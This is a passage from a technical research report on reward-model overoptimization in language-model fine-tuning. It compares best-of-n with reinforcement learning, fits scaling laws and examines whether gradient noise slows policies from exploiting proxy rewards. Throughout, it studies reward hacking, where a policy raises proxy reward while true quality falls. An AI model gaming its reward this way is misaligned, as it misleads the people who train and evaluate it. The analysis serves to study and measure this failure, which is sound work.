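Best-of-n peaks at about 148 responses per prompt. Reaching a KL divergence of 55 nats would take about $10^{24}$ responses per prompt. At 9 nats, best-of-n has lost a quarter of its gain while reinforcement learning is still improving, so comparing the two at equal KL makes reinforcement learning look much more resistant to overoptimization.

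The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all proxies and $\beta$ fell as they grew, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline in gold reward. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

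### Different KL, similar proxy-gold curves

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. But the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but later reached a higher peak in gold reward.

To see why the curves might be similar, let $m(s)$ be the average gold reward of the initial policy's responses with proxy reward $s$. Best-of-n chooses responses only by their proxy reward, so its expected gold reward is the average of $m(s)$ over the proxy rewards of the responses it picks. If $m$ is a straight line, every method that selects only by proxy reward has the same proxy-gold curve, however strongly it optimizes.

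Gao and colleagues give a case where $m$ is a straight line. If gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal error, then each unit of proxy reward brings

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

units of gold reward. With equal variances, half of the gain in proxy reward is real. Gold reward never falls in this model, so the declines in the experiments must have another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, for which its scores stop tracking quality.

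By the same argument, if $m$ is a straight line, noise can improve the policy and lift a run above the shared curve only by making training favour, among responses with the same proxy reward, those with higher gold reward. Policy-gradient training could do this in principle, because changing the parameters to favour one response also changes the probabilities of others.

The higher peak of reinforcement learning does not show that gradient noise helps, because PPO differs from best-of-n in many ways besides having that noise. PPO can produce responses that the initial policy would almost never give, and what it learns from one prompt carries over to others. It also had the larger gap early on, whereas protection from noise should have made the gap smaller. A proper test would compare PPO runs with different amounts of gradient noise. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy, its training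 data, the size of the policy and the KL penalty, but they used the same PPO settings throughout and did not vary the variance of the gradient estimate.

Their experiments with the KL penalty give another reason to distrust KL as a measure. At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had the same gold reward as runs without one, but more proxy reward. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) similarly reports that, when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems, runs with a stronger penalty reached the same training reward at a lower KL divergence. The KL divergence at a given reward therefore depends on the details of training.

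### How noise inflates KL

Gradient noise is one of those details. The following calculation is original to this report and assumes small updates, a true gradient $g$ that stays constant throughout the run, and noise that is independent across updates.

For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. The matrix $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the policy's output distribution responds to a change in each direction. Each update adds $\alpha(g + \varepsilon_t)$ to the parameters, where $\alpha$ is now the learning rate and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. After $T$ updates, the expected divergence is

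$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}] \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\Big(T^2\, g^\top F g + T \operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma)\Big)$$

The first term comes from directed movement, where all the steps point the same way, so the distance grows as $T$ and the divergence as $T^2$. The second comes from random movement, where the steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ and the divergence as $T$.

The expected gain in proxy reward is approximately $\alpha T\lVert g\rVert^2$, which does not depend on the noise. Noise therefore adds KL without adding reward. Near a peak, noise also reduces the reward, because of the curvature term from the argument for protection.

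The two contributions to KL are equal after

$$T_\times = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma)}{g^\top F g}$$

updates. Noise contributes more before that point and less after it. Doubling the batch size halves $\Sigma$, so it also halves $T_\times$.

The measurements by Li, Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of $T_\times$. With 128 prompts per update, the noise was about five times as long as the true gradient, and the squared ratio of their lengths was about 29. If the output distribution were equally sensitive to parameter changes in every direction, $T_\times$ would be about 29 updates. Noise would then account for three-quarters of the KL divergence after 10 updates, half after 29 and a fifth after 120.

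The real share could be higher, because the noise tends to be largest in the directions that change the policy's outputs most. This is because policy-gradient noise comes from random multiples of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and $F$ is the covariance of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Unless the true gradient is concentrated in the same directions, $T_\times$ will be larger than the estimate.

A second example shows how this distorts a comparison. Suppose two runs both gain 0.01 of proxy reward per update, and both have a gold reward of $s - 0.5s^2$ when their proxy reward is $s$. Gold reward peaks at 0.5, when proxy reward is 1. After $T$ updates, directed movement has added $0.001T^2$ nats of KL to each run. Noise has added another $0.1T$ nats to the noisy run and none to the quiet run.

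| KL divergence (nats) | Quiet run: proxy reward | Quiet run: gold reward | Noisy run: proxy reward | Noisy run: gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.56 | 0.34 |

The quiet and noisy runs have exactly the same gold reward at the same proxy reward, so the noise neither protects nor harms. At a KL of 40 nats, noise appears to protect because the quiet run has lost all its gains while the noisy run has kept two-thirds of the peak. At 10 nats, noise appears slightly harmful. These differences arise because the noisy run has made fewer updates by the time it reaches each KL value.

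The distortion would also affect a fitted law. The quiet run peaks at 10 nats and the noisy one at 20, with the same gold reward. Since $R^* = \beta d^*$ under the reinforcement learning formula, matching the two peaks gives the noisy run a $\beta$ about 30% lower. Gao and colleagues interpret a lower $\beta$ as a sign of a more robust reward model, but both runs use the same reward model.

### What the growth of KL shows about noise

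The calculation suggests a way to check how much of the KL in a run comes from noise. If a share $q$ of the KL comes from random movement, the slope of a log-log plot of KL against the number of updates is $2(1-q) + q = 2 - q$. A slope of 2 means all the movement is directed, and a slope of 1 means it is all random.

Gao and colleagues found that KL grew approximately quadratically without a penalty, so directed movement probably accounted for most of the KL in their runs. Noise could still have contributed a fifth, because a slope of 1.8 would also look roughly quadratic. The check is imperfect because the gradient changes during a real run. A gradient that keeps changing direction lowers the slope even without noise, and one that grows over time raises it.

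If most of the movement was directed, noise cannot be the main reason why reinforcement learning used so much more KL divergence than best-of-n. Another likely reason is that ordinary gradient steps gain reward inefficiently. For a small step, the direction $F^{-1}g$ gains the most reward for a given KL divergence, while the plain gradient $g$ can change the outputs in many ways that bring little reward.

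Noise should be easiest to see at the start of a run. While random movement dominates, both KL and proxy reward grow in proportion to $T$, so proxy reward plotted against $d$ should start nearly flat and then straighten into a line. Gao and colleagues mention a bend in proxy reward at low KL but do not investigate its cause.

### Comparing runs at the same proxy reward

The proxy-gold curve is a fairer way to compare noise levels, because random drift that changes neither reward doesn't move a run on the curve. Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as an alternative measure of optimization because the algorithm directly maximizes it. The curve also remains usable with reference resets, which make the current policy the new reference and so return the measured KL to zero without changing either reward.

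Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, turn this comparison into a single number, the *capture index*:

$$\mathrm{CI} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

They first put both rewards on the same scale. The index is 0 if all the gain in proxy reward is real, 1 if none of it is, and above 1 if gold reward has fallen. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 updates with RLOO, using 64 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, and compared them with best-of-n up to 256 responses. Policies and proxies came from two families of models, Qwen and Llama:

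| Policy and proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning after 600 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

At a KL divergence of 4 nats, reinforcement learning had the lower index in three of the four pairings. The reinforcement learning runs continued to between 112 and 261 nats, but best-of-n with 256 responses reaches at most about 4.5. Comparing the two methods at equal KL therefore covers only the beginning of a reinforcement learning run.

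The capture index can also mislead, because it rises as a run continues. In one run it went from 0.07 after 50 updates to 0.39 after 600. A noisy run that has gained less proxy reward will tend to have a lower index even if it follows the same proxy-gold curve, so comparing indexes is fair only between runs with equal proxy gains. Wang and colleagues also found that gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to their KL penalty. They did not vary the batch size, so their results cannot show what noise contributed.

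Random measurement error can also look like overoptimization. The usual measure of harm is the drop in gold reward from its highest point to the end of the run, and the highest of many uncertain measurements is probably too high by luck. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with no real decline, the measured drop still averaged 0.09 standard deviations. Smoothing the curve first reduced it to 0.02. An experiment on gradient noise needs the same smoothing, since a run with more gradient noise may also fluctuate more between evaluations.

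When no gold model is available, a second reward model can take its place. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The scores agreed early in training and later diverged, with the other model giving the lower score. This method misses any exploit that raises both scores.

### Later laws

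Overoptimization also appears in methods that use neither a separate reward model nor policy gradients. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy on a fixed set of comparisons by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big]\Big), \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are again the chosen and rejected responses, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

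This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The shape of these curves is therefore not enough to identify the kind of optimizer that produced them. DPO's gradient noise comes from training on random batches of comparisons, not from sampling the policy's responses.

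Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to the objective, which many different policies can satisfy equally well. Suppose the data contain one comparison ranking response A above B, another ranking B above A, and none involving a third response, C. A policy that splits its probability between A and B minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that always gives C. The training algorithm determines which of these solutions the policy reaches, so implicit regularization could matter here.

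The proxy-gold curve is hard to use with DPO because there is no separate proxy reward. DPO defines an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, but Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well it predicted preferences and how good the model's summaries were. Having another model judge fresh responses during training solves this problem. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used DPO this way for creative writing, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and a gold judge of 32 billion. They plotted gold ratings against proxy ratings, but chose not to derive a precise law from their KL data because earlier processing had smoothed some values and made some negative.

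Their results on policy size differ from those of Gao and colleagues. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating after about 130 updates and a 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made almost no difference to when gold reward peaked, but they compared policies at equal KL. A larger policy may learn more per update, so an earlier peak does not by itself show that it exploits the judge more at the same proxy rating.

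The most recent law concerns how much gold reward a given KL divergence can buy. Aouad and colleagues proved in September 2026 that, if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain in gold reward from a KL divergence of $K$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The amount of preference data sets another limit. A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above the mean. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

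$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward, although for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fit about as well. The law also held when they randomly changed a third of the preference labels, but those errors become part of the reward model, so they are not gradient noise.

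Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and exponential tilting as their optimizers and left policy training to future work. Exponential tilting reweights responses in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward. Both methods select only by proxy reward, and neither involves gradient noise.

Their law suggests letting the KL budget grow with $\log M$, but gradient noise affects how well that advice works. The bound gives the maximum gain possible at a given KL divergence, and a policy can move that far without gaining anything. In the example of the quiet and noisy runs, a budget of 10 nats stops the quiet run exactly at its peak, but stops the noisy run at a proxy reward of 0.62, when gold reward is still rising. A budget calibrated on best-of-n could therefore be too strict for noisy policy-gradient training, and it would offer less assurance for either method if the reward errors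 were heavy-tailed.

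## How noise regularizes training in supervised learning

The premise that noise steers training towards flat or simple solutions comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers. Training minimizes a *loss* $L(\theta)$, the average error over all $N$ examples, so the sharp and flat points are minima instead of maxima. Each step of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the gradient of the loss from a *minibatch* of $n$ examples. SGD makes many passes through the dataset, called *epochs*.

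Gradient noise in supervised learning comes from the random choice of minibatch. The gradient on the full dataset is a finite sum, so researchers can compute it exactly and train without noise for comparison.

Large networks can usually fit their training data perfectly in many different ways. These solutions make different predictions on new examples, and the training algorithm determines which one a run reaches. Noise can therefore affect test accuracy even if it doesn't change how well the network fits its training data.

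### Small batches and flat minima

Much of this research goes back to *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), in which Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks on image and speech data, first with batches of 256 examples and then with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both batch sizes gave high training accuracy, but the networks trained with large batches were less accurate on test data in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because test accuracy did not peak and then fall.

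They measured sharpness by the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around the solution. For one image classifier, sharpness was 8.7 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training. They argued that noise pushes the parameters out of narrow basins until they reach one wide enough to hold them.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argued that longer training and better settings could close much of the gap. Later work replaced the general idea of escaping basins with effects that researchers can calculate.

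### A penalty from finite steps

One of these effects needs no noise at all. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent would follow a smooth path down the loss. Real steps have a finite size and land slightly off that path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that they stay closer to the smooth path of a modified loss:

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\alpha}{4}\lVert \nabla L\rVert^2$$

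Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. To derive the penalty, follow the smooth path of the original loss for a time $\alpha$. The gradient changes along the way, so the path ends at approximately

$$\theta - \alpha\nabla L + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}H\nabla L$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A gradient descent step uses the starting gradient throughout, so it lacks the last term. Adding the penalty to the loss moves the end of the smooth path by $-\frac{\alpha^2}{4}\nabla\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 = -\frac{\alpha^2}{2}H\nabla L$, which cancels that term.

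For example, let $L = \theta^2/2$, starting at $\theta = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.2. One step of gradient descent reaches 0.800. The smooth path reaches 0.819 on the original loss and 0.803 on the modified loss.

The penalty is zero at every minimum, because the gradient is zero there. Barrett and Dherin note that it therefore does not help a run escape from a local minimum. But it changes the path the run takes, which can affect which perfect fit the run reaches when those fits form a continuous set. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that predicts $y$ as $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are the parameters. If the only example has $x = y = 1$, every pair with $ab = 1$ fits perfectly, and the total curvature of the loss at such a point is $a^2 + b^2$. This is 2 at $a = b = 1$, but about 16 at $a = 4$, $b = 1/4$. In their simulations, larger learning rates led to flatter points on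 this curve.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimated the strength of the penalty from a network's training updates. They measured how far the updates departed from the smooth path and fitted the penalty strength that best explained the departures. Their estimates matched the predicted $\alpha/4$.

### A second penalty from minibatches

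With minibatches, each step departs in the same way from the smooth path for its own minibatch, so the penalty applies to every minibatch's gradient separately. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the combined effect when training shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch. Averaged over the possible orders, the parameters follow the smooth path of

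$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\alpha}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{4n}\,\Gamma$$

if the dataset is much larger than a minibatch. $\Gamma$ is the average squared distance between the gradient for one example and the gradient for the full dataset. The last term appears because noise adds its variance, here $\Gamma/n$, to the average squared length of the gradient.

When noise dominates, the strength of the penalty depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Doubling the batch size halves the $\Gamma$ term if the learning rate stays fixed, but leaves it unchanged if the learning rate doubles too.

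The $\Gamma$ term favours solutions where the examples have similar gradients. It is zero only where every example's gradient is the same, as at a perfect fit. At a minimum, the individual gradients can cancel without each being zero, so the term can move the minimum.

This penalty requires finite steps and minibatches that differ from each other, but not randomness. Smith and colleagues show that going through the minibatches in a fixed order and then in reverse gives the same penalty, to the accuracy of their calculation.

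They tested the formula by training an image classifier with a learning rate one-eighth of the best one and adding the penalty to the loss. Test accuracy rose, and the best penalty strength matched the best learning rate in ordinary training, as the formula predicts.

The derivation describes only the average over many orders, not a single run, and it assumes that $\alpha N/n$ is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. For 50,000 images, minibatches of 32 and their best learning rate of 1/64, this quantity is about 24, so the formula worked far outside the range where the derivation guarantees it.

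### Noise that shrinks unneeded parameters

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) gives the clearest proof that noise itself can lead to a simpler solution. Its model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, where each weight is a difference of two squared parameters, $w_+^2 - w_-^2$. One simulation used 40 examples with 100 inputs each, and only 5 of those inputs affected the output. Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly, but the ones that predict new examples well are *sparse*, with most weights close to zero.

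Without noise, the solution depends on the initial size $a$ of the parameters. A small start leads to sparse weights, while a large start spreads the weight over many inputs. Pesme and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SGD reaches the solution that noiseless training would have reached from a smaller start:

$$a_\infty = a\,\exp\!\Big(-2\alpha c\int_0^\infty L(t)\,dt\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the average squared value of that input, and $L(t)$ is the loss at time $t$. If the exponent is $-1$, the noisy run ends at the same point as a noiseless run with an initialization about a third as large.

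This happens because the noise in each parameter is proportional to the parameter itself. Repeated random multiplication tends to shrink a number. For example, adding 10% and then removing 10% leaves 99% of the original. The gradient rebuilds the parameters needed to fit the data, and the rest stay small.

The noise also shrinks as the loss falls and disappears when the model fits the training data perfectly. A run that converges slowly keeps a high loss for longer, so it gets more noise and ends with a sparser solution. Noise does more than delay training here, because the noisy run reaches the same training loss as the noiseless run but has a lower error on new data. In reward fine-tuning, the equivalent is a higher gold reward at the same proxy reward.

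*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a different result in a closely related kind of network, which multiplies several full matrices of weights. These networks learn the features of the data one at a time, starting with the strongest. The noise along each feature peaks before the network has fully learned that feature, then fades to zero. Noise mainly made each feature take longer to learn. It did not change the order of learning or, when the labels were exact, the final solution.

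The proof assumes that the weight matrices stay aligned and balanced, although experiments without that assumption gave qualitatively similar results. Most of the runs used fresh examples for every update, so they had no fixed dataset to overfit.

### Random errors in the labels

Minibatch noise disappears at a perfect fit, but *label noise* does not. To create it, researchers add a fresh random error to the correct answers at every step. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, showed that near a perfect fit this noise acts like a penalty on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result from the neighbourhood of one solution to a whole run. For small learning rates, their modified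 loss is

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{4n}\operatorname{tr}H$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label errors and $\operatorname{tr}H$ is the total curvature.

The formula comes from a balance between label noise and the gradient. The noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, but the gradient also pulls the parameters back hardest in those directions. The parameters therefore fluctuate equally in every curved direction, with variance $\alpha\sigma^2/2n$. Averaging the loss over these fluctuations adds half the variance times the total curvature, which is the penalty above. This penalty remains even at a perfect fit, so training keeps drifting towards flatter solutions.

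Damian and colleagues tested this by starting an image classifier at two solutions that fit the training data perfectly but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%. Ordinary SGD could not leave either solution, because the gradient for every example was zero. When they flipped each label with probability 0.2 at every step, training moved to much flatter solutions. Starting from the 76% solution, it reached the same test accuracy as ordinary SGD from a random start, and starting from the 48% solution, it came within one percentage point.

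Label noise can also reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose only $\kappa$ of $d$ inputs matter. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) proves that, in a model like Pesme and colleagues', SGD with label noise needs about $\kappa\ln d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Noiseless gradient descent from the same large initialization needs a number proportional to $d$.

The distribution of the noise matters as well as its size. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier with large batches and compared two kinds of added noise. Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points, even after they tuned its strength. Label noise improved it by about 15 points and matched small-batch training.

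HaoChen and colleagues explain the difference by separating two effects of noise. Any noise can push a run out of a sharp minimum. If the size of the noise depends on the parameters, it also drives the run towards regions where the noise is weaker. Uniform Gaussian noise has only the first effect.

### Noise as temperature

A popular explanation compares gradient noise to heat. If the noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, the parameters would move like a particle shaken by heat. In the long run, the probability of finding them near a point would be proportional to $e^{-L/T}$, where $L$ is the loss at that point and the temperature $T$ rises with the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

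At equal depth, a wide basin holds more probability than a narrow one because it contains more points with low loss. In one dimension, a basin with 100 times the curvature holds a tenth as much probability. When the depths differ, the ratio also depends on the temperature $T$. If the sharp basin is deeper by 1, it is 15 times as likely as the flat one at $T = 0.2$, but only about a quarter as likely at $T = 1$. If the same holds for rewards, more noise would make a run less likely to settle on a tall, narrow peak.

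Minibatch noise violates both assumptions because it is much stronger in some directions than in others and its size changes with the loss. In the networks that Corlouer and colleagues studied, the long-run distribution collapsed to the noiseless solution when the labels were exact. It resembled the thermal distribution only when the researchers added label noise.

Smith and colleagues tested the temperature explanation by replacing each update with 16 updates on the same minibatch, each with a sixteenth of the learning rate. This leaves the temperature the same but makes the finite-step penalty 16 times weaker. The best test accuracy across learning rates fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, so temperature alone cannot explain the benefit of SGD.

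*The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) instead explains the preference for flat minima by stability. In a basin with curvature $h$, a full-batch step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \alpha h$, so the run can settle there only if $\alpha h$ is below 2. If half the examples have curvature 0 and half have curvature $2h$, a step on one random example multiplies the distance by either 1 or $1 - 2\alpha h$, and the average squared distance shrinks only if $\alpha h$ is below 1. Sampling therefore halves the largest curvature at which the run can settle. Noise of constant size would not change this limit, because it does not grow as the parameters move away from the minimum.

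Adding uniform noise also doesn't remove the effect of minibatches. Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, trained networks on ImageNet, a large image dataset, and added uniform Gaussian noise larger than the gradients. Small batches still gave better test accuracy than large ones with the same amount of added noise.

These results suggest that lower variance does not always mean weaker regularization. Two changes that reduce the total variance by the same amount can have different effects, depending on which part of the noise they remove.

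### Matching SGD without noise

If noise helps by adding a penalty, a developer could add the penalty directly and remove the noise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, did this with an image classifier and CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images:

| Training method | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with minibatches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
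| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Same, with a limit on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Same, with the gradient penalty and double the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Geiping and colleagues used the penalty that Smith and colleagues had derived. Geiping's group divided the images into fixed blocks and penalized the squared gradient of each block, so the penalty included the variation in gradients between examples. Adding it to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only to 95.81%, which makes sense if SGD already applies it implicitly.

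Geiping and colleagues closed 18.4 points of the 20.3-point gap by training longer and limiting the gradient's length, before they added any explicit penalty. Most of noisy training's apparent advantage therefore came from easier optimization with settings that suited small batches. The penalty and the higher learning rate it made possible closed another 1.8 points.

These runs still used random crops and reflections of the images. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues created ten altered versions of every image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Injecting noise worked much worse. With the original full-batch settings, additive Gaussian noise lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%.

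The experiments show that at least these image classifiers can generalize well without gradient noise. Noise may still have an effect, because SGD may reach the same result through its implicit penalty. The findings weaken one step in the argument that noise protects against overoptimization, the inference that lower variance leads to more exploitation. Even if noise regularizes training usefully, a developer who reduces the variance could replace the lost regularization with an explicit penalty.

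An explicit penalty may not always adequately replace gradient noise. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) proved in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* that on some convex problems, where every local minimum is also global, SGD reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps while full-batch descent needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$. For an error of 0.1, that is 100 steps against 10,000, ignoring constants. Adding a regularizer to the loss essentially does not remove the difference. These are worst-case problems, so the result does not contradict the image experiments.

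Some kinds of noise may not correspond to any fixed penalty. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever, which it could not do if it were steadily descending a single modified loss. Rudoler and colleagues found a practical example in dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They estimated the closest penalty on the squared size of the weights and retrained the networks with that penalty instead of dropout, but the new networks did not match the originals' test performance.

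## Whether that theory carries over to policy gradients

The evidence that noise regularizes training comes from networks trained on the same examples many times, which can fit the accidental features of those examples. In reward fine-tuning, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and the main danger is errors in the reward, which sampling more responses does not correct. Both differences weaken the premise that gradient noise steers training towards flat or simple solutions.

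### Training on fresh examples

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether small batches still help when a network sees each example only once. They trained three networks with several batch sizes, using either a large dataset in a single pass or a small subset in repeated passes:

| Network | Single-pass data | Data for repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images | 50,000 images |
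| ConvNext-T, an image classifier | ImageNet | 128,000 images |
| GPT-2-small, a language model | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens |

Runs were compared after equal numbers of updates. With repeated passes over the training data, large batches did better at first, but small batches eventually gave better results on test data. In a single pass, larger batches did better throughout.

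Noise could have led the single-pass runs to worse solutions or slowed them along the same path. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues raised GPT-2-small's batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 updates, without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used the larger batch from the start, but some updates behind. The image classifier trained on CIFAR-5m joined the low-noise curve with no delay.

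After the increase in batch size, the model from the noisy run also matched the predictions of a low-noise model with the same loss about as closely as two low-noise models matched each other's.

In fine-tuning, the equivalent would be a noisy run that reaches the same policy, with the same exploits, as a low-noise run at the same proxy reward. Noise would then slow exploitation without leading to a better policy. It could also hide how far exploitation had gone, because lowering the learning rate at the end of a run removes noise and could cause a sudden jump in proxy reward.

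Vyas and colleagues also proved that, for quadratic losses with Gaussian noise of constant size, the parameters on average follow exactly the path of noiseless training, and more noise never lowers the expected loss. But a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so it has no flatter regions for noise to push the parameters toward.

They did not test reinforcement learning, and their "single pass" through ImageNet was ten passes with randomly altered images. They also found that weight decay, an explicit penalty on large parameters, could improve single-pass training, so regularization can still help with fresh data even though gradient noise did not provide it in these experiments.

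### Diffusion instead of a shuffling penalty

The penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for minibatch training depends on shuffling a fixed dataset, as two consecutive updates show. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the loss on the first minibatch and $H_2$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the second. The first update moves the parameters, which changes the second update by $\alpha^2 H_2 g_1$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

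If the minibatches are independent, this change averages $\alpha^2 Hg$, as in noiseless training. With shuffling, the second minibatch contains no examples from the first, so their sampling errors tend to be opposite. This shifts the average, and over an epoch the shifts add up to the penalty on differences between minibatches.

A policy that writes new responses after every update is closer to the independent case. Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, model independent sampling as a diffusion, a smooth path with continual random kicks. For maximizing an expected reward $R$, their equation becomes

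$$d\theta = \nabla\Big(R - \frac{\alpha}{4}\lVert\nabla R\rVert^2\Big)dt + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\Sigma^{1/2}\,dW$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient noise, $W$ is standard Brownian motion, and each update corresponds to a time step of $\alpha$. The first term contains the finite-step penalty, which also applies to noiseless training. Noise appears only in the second term, so there is no separate penalty on gradient variance. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses the same kind of equation for single-pass training, but a different one for shuffled data.

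Smith and colleagues point out that the balance between random and systematic effects also changes. With independent sampling, the variance of the parameters is proportional to $\alpha$ and the systematic shift to $\alpha^2$. With shuffling, both first appear at order $\alpha^2$, because sampling errors largely cancel by the end of an epoch.

Diffusion can still favour flat regions through the curvature of the reward, but the minibatch penalty that worked well in the image experiments does not carry over directly.

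Fine-tuning involves some repetition because developers often reuse prompts. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) includes runs that repeat a small set of prompts until they reach a fixed data budget. The model still generates new responses each time, so shuffling affects only the noise from the choice of prompts. Gong and colleagues measured that share of the noise and found that it varied widely between tasks. Some algorithms, including PPO, also make several updates from one set of responses, and a shuffling penalty could apply within that set.

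### Reward errors are part of the objective

In supervised learning, gradient noise and overfitting both come from having a limited sample of examples. In fine-tuning, gradient noise comes from sampling, but exploits come from the reward. Let $J_{\text{gold}}$ be the policy's expected gold reward and $J_{\text{error}}$ the expected difference between proxy and gold reward. An unbiased gradient estimate is then

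$$\hat g = \nabla J_{\text{gold}} + \nabla J_{\text{error}} + \varepsilon$$

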